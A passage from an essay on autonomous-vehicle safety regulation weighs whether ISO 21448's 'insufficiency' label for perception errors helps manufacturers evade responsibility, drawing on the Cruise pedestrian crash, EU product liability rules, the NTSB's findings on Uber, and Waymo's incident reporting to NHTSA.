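Calling a perception error an insufficiency could make it easier for a company to avoid responsibility. A fault implies that somebody made a mistake or a part broke, and people expect the company to fix it, whereas an insufficiency can sound like a natural limit of the technology. ISO 21448 also allows a manufacturer to release a car with known weaknesses if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the people who bear that risk, such as pedestrians, have no part in the decision.

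Cruise's conduct partly supports the objection. Koopman reports that staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the system could have tracked the pedestrian. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare edge case and kept the fleet running, citing the company's overall safety record. A manufacturer may legitimately weigh rare events against a criterion it set before release, but doing so for the first time on the night of a serious injury looks much more like an excuse.

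But a narrower vocabulary that counted only faults would have served the pedestrian worse. Exponent's finding about the work orders could then have settled most of the case, leaving a wrong label in a map as the remaining fault. The category of insufficiency gives engineers a reason to ask why the car lost track of a person directly in front of it and why it moved before anyone knew where she was. Koopman draws the related lesson that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

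Calling a perception error an insufficiency rather than a malfunction doesn't remove legal responsibility. Cruise and Waymo had to recall software without any finding of a broken part, and the new European product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were at fault. A documented insufficiency can even strengthen a claim. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is hard to maintain if the manufacturer's own safety file lists the condition that triggered the error, such as umbrellas at dusk.

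This could tempt a company not to look closely for triggering conditions. However, ISO 21448 requires that search, and a safety file that lists none would be difficult to defend in court. The NTSB likewise criticised Uber after the Tempe crash for failing to manage limitations that it should have expected.

The objection is more convincing for companies' reports to regulators. Waymo gave no cause in its reports on the gates and the construction zones, and its descriptions leave unclear whether the cars failed to detect the obstacle or responded badly to it. Calling the problem a "fault" would add no information. NHTSA would learn more if manufacturers had to state what the system reported, what was there, and under which conditions the two differed. It could then check a software update against those conditions, instead of waiting to see whether the incidents continue.
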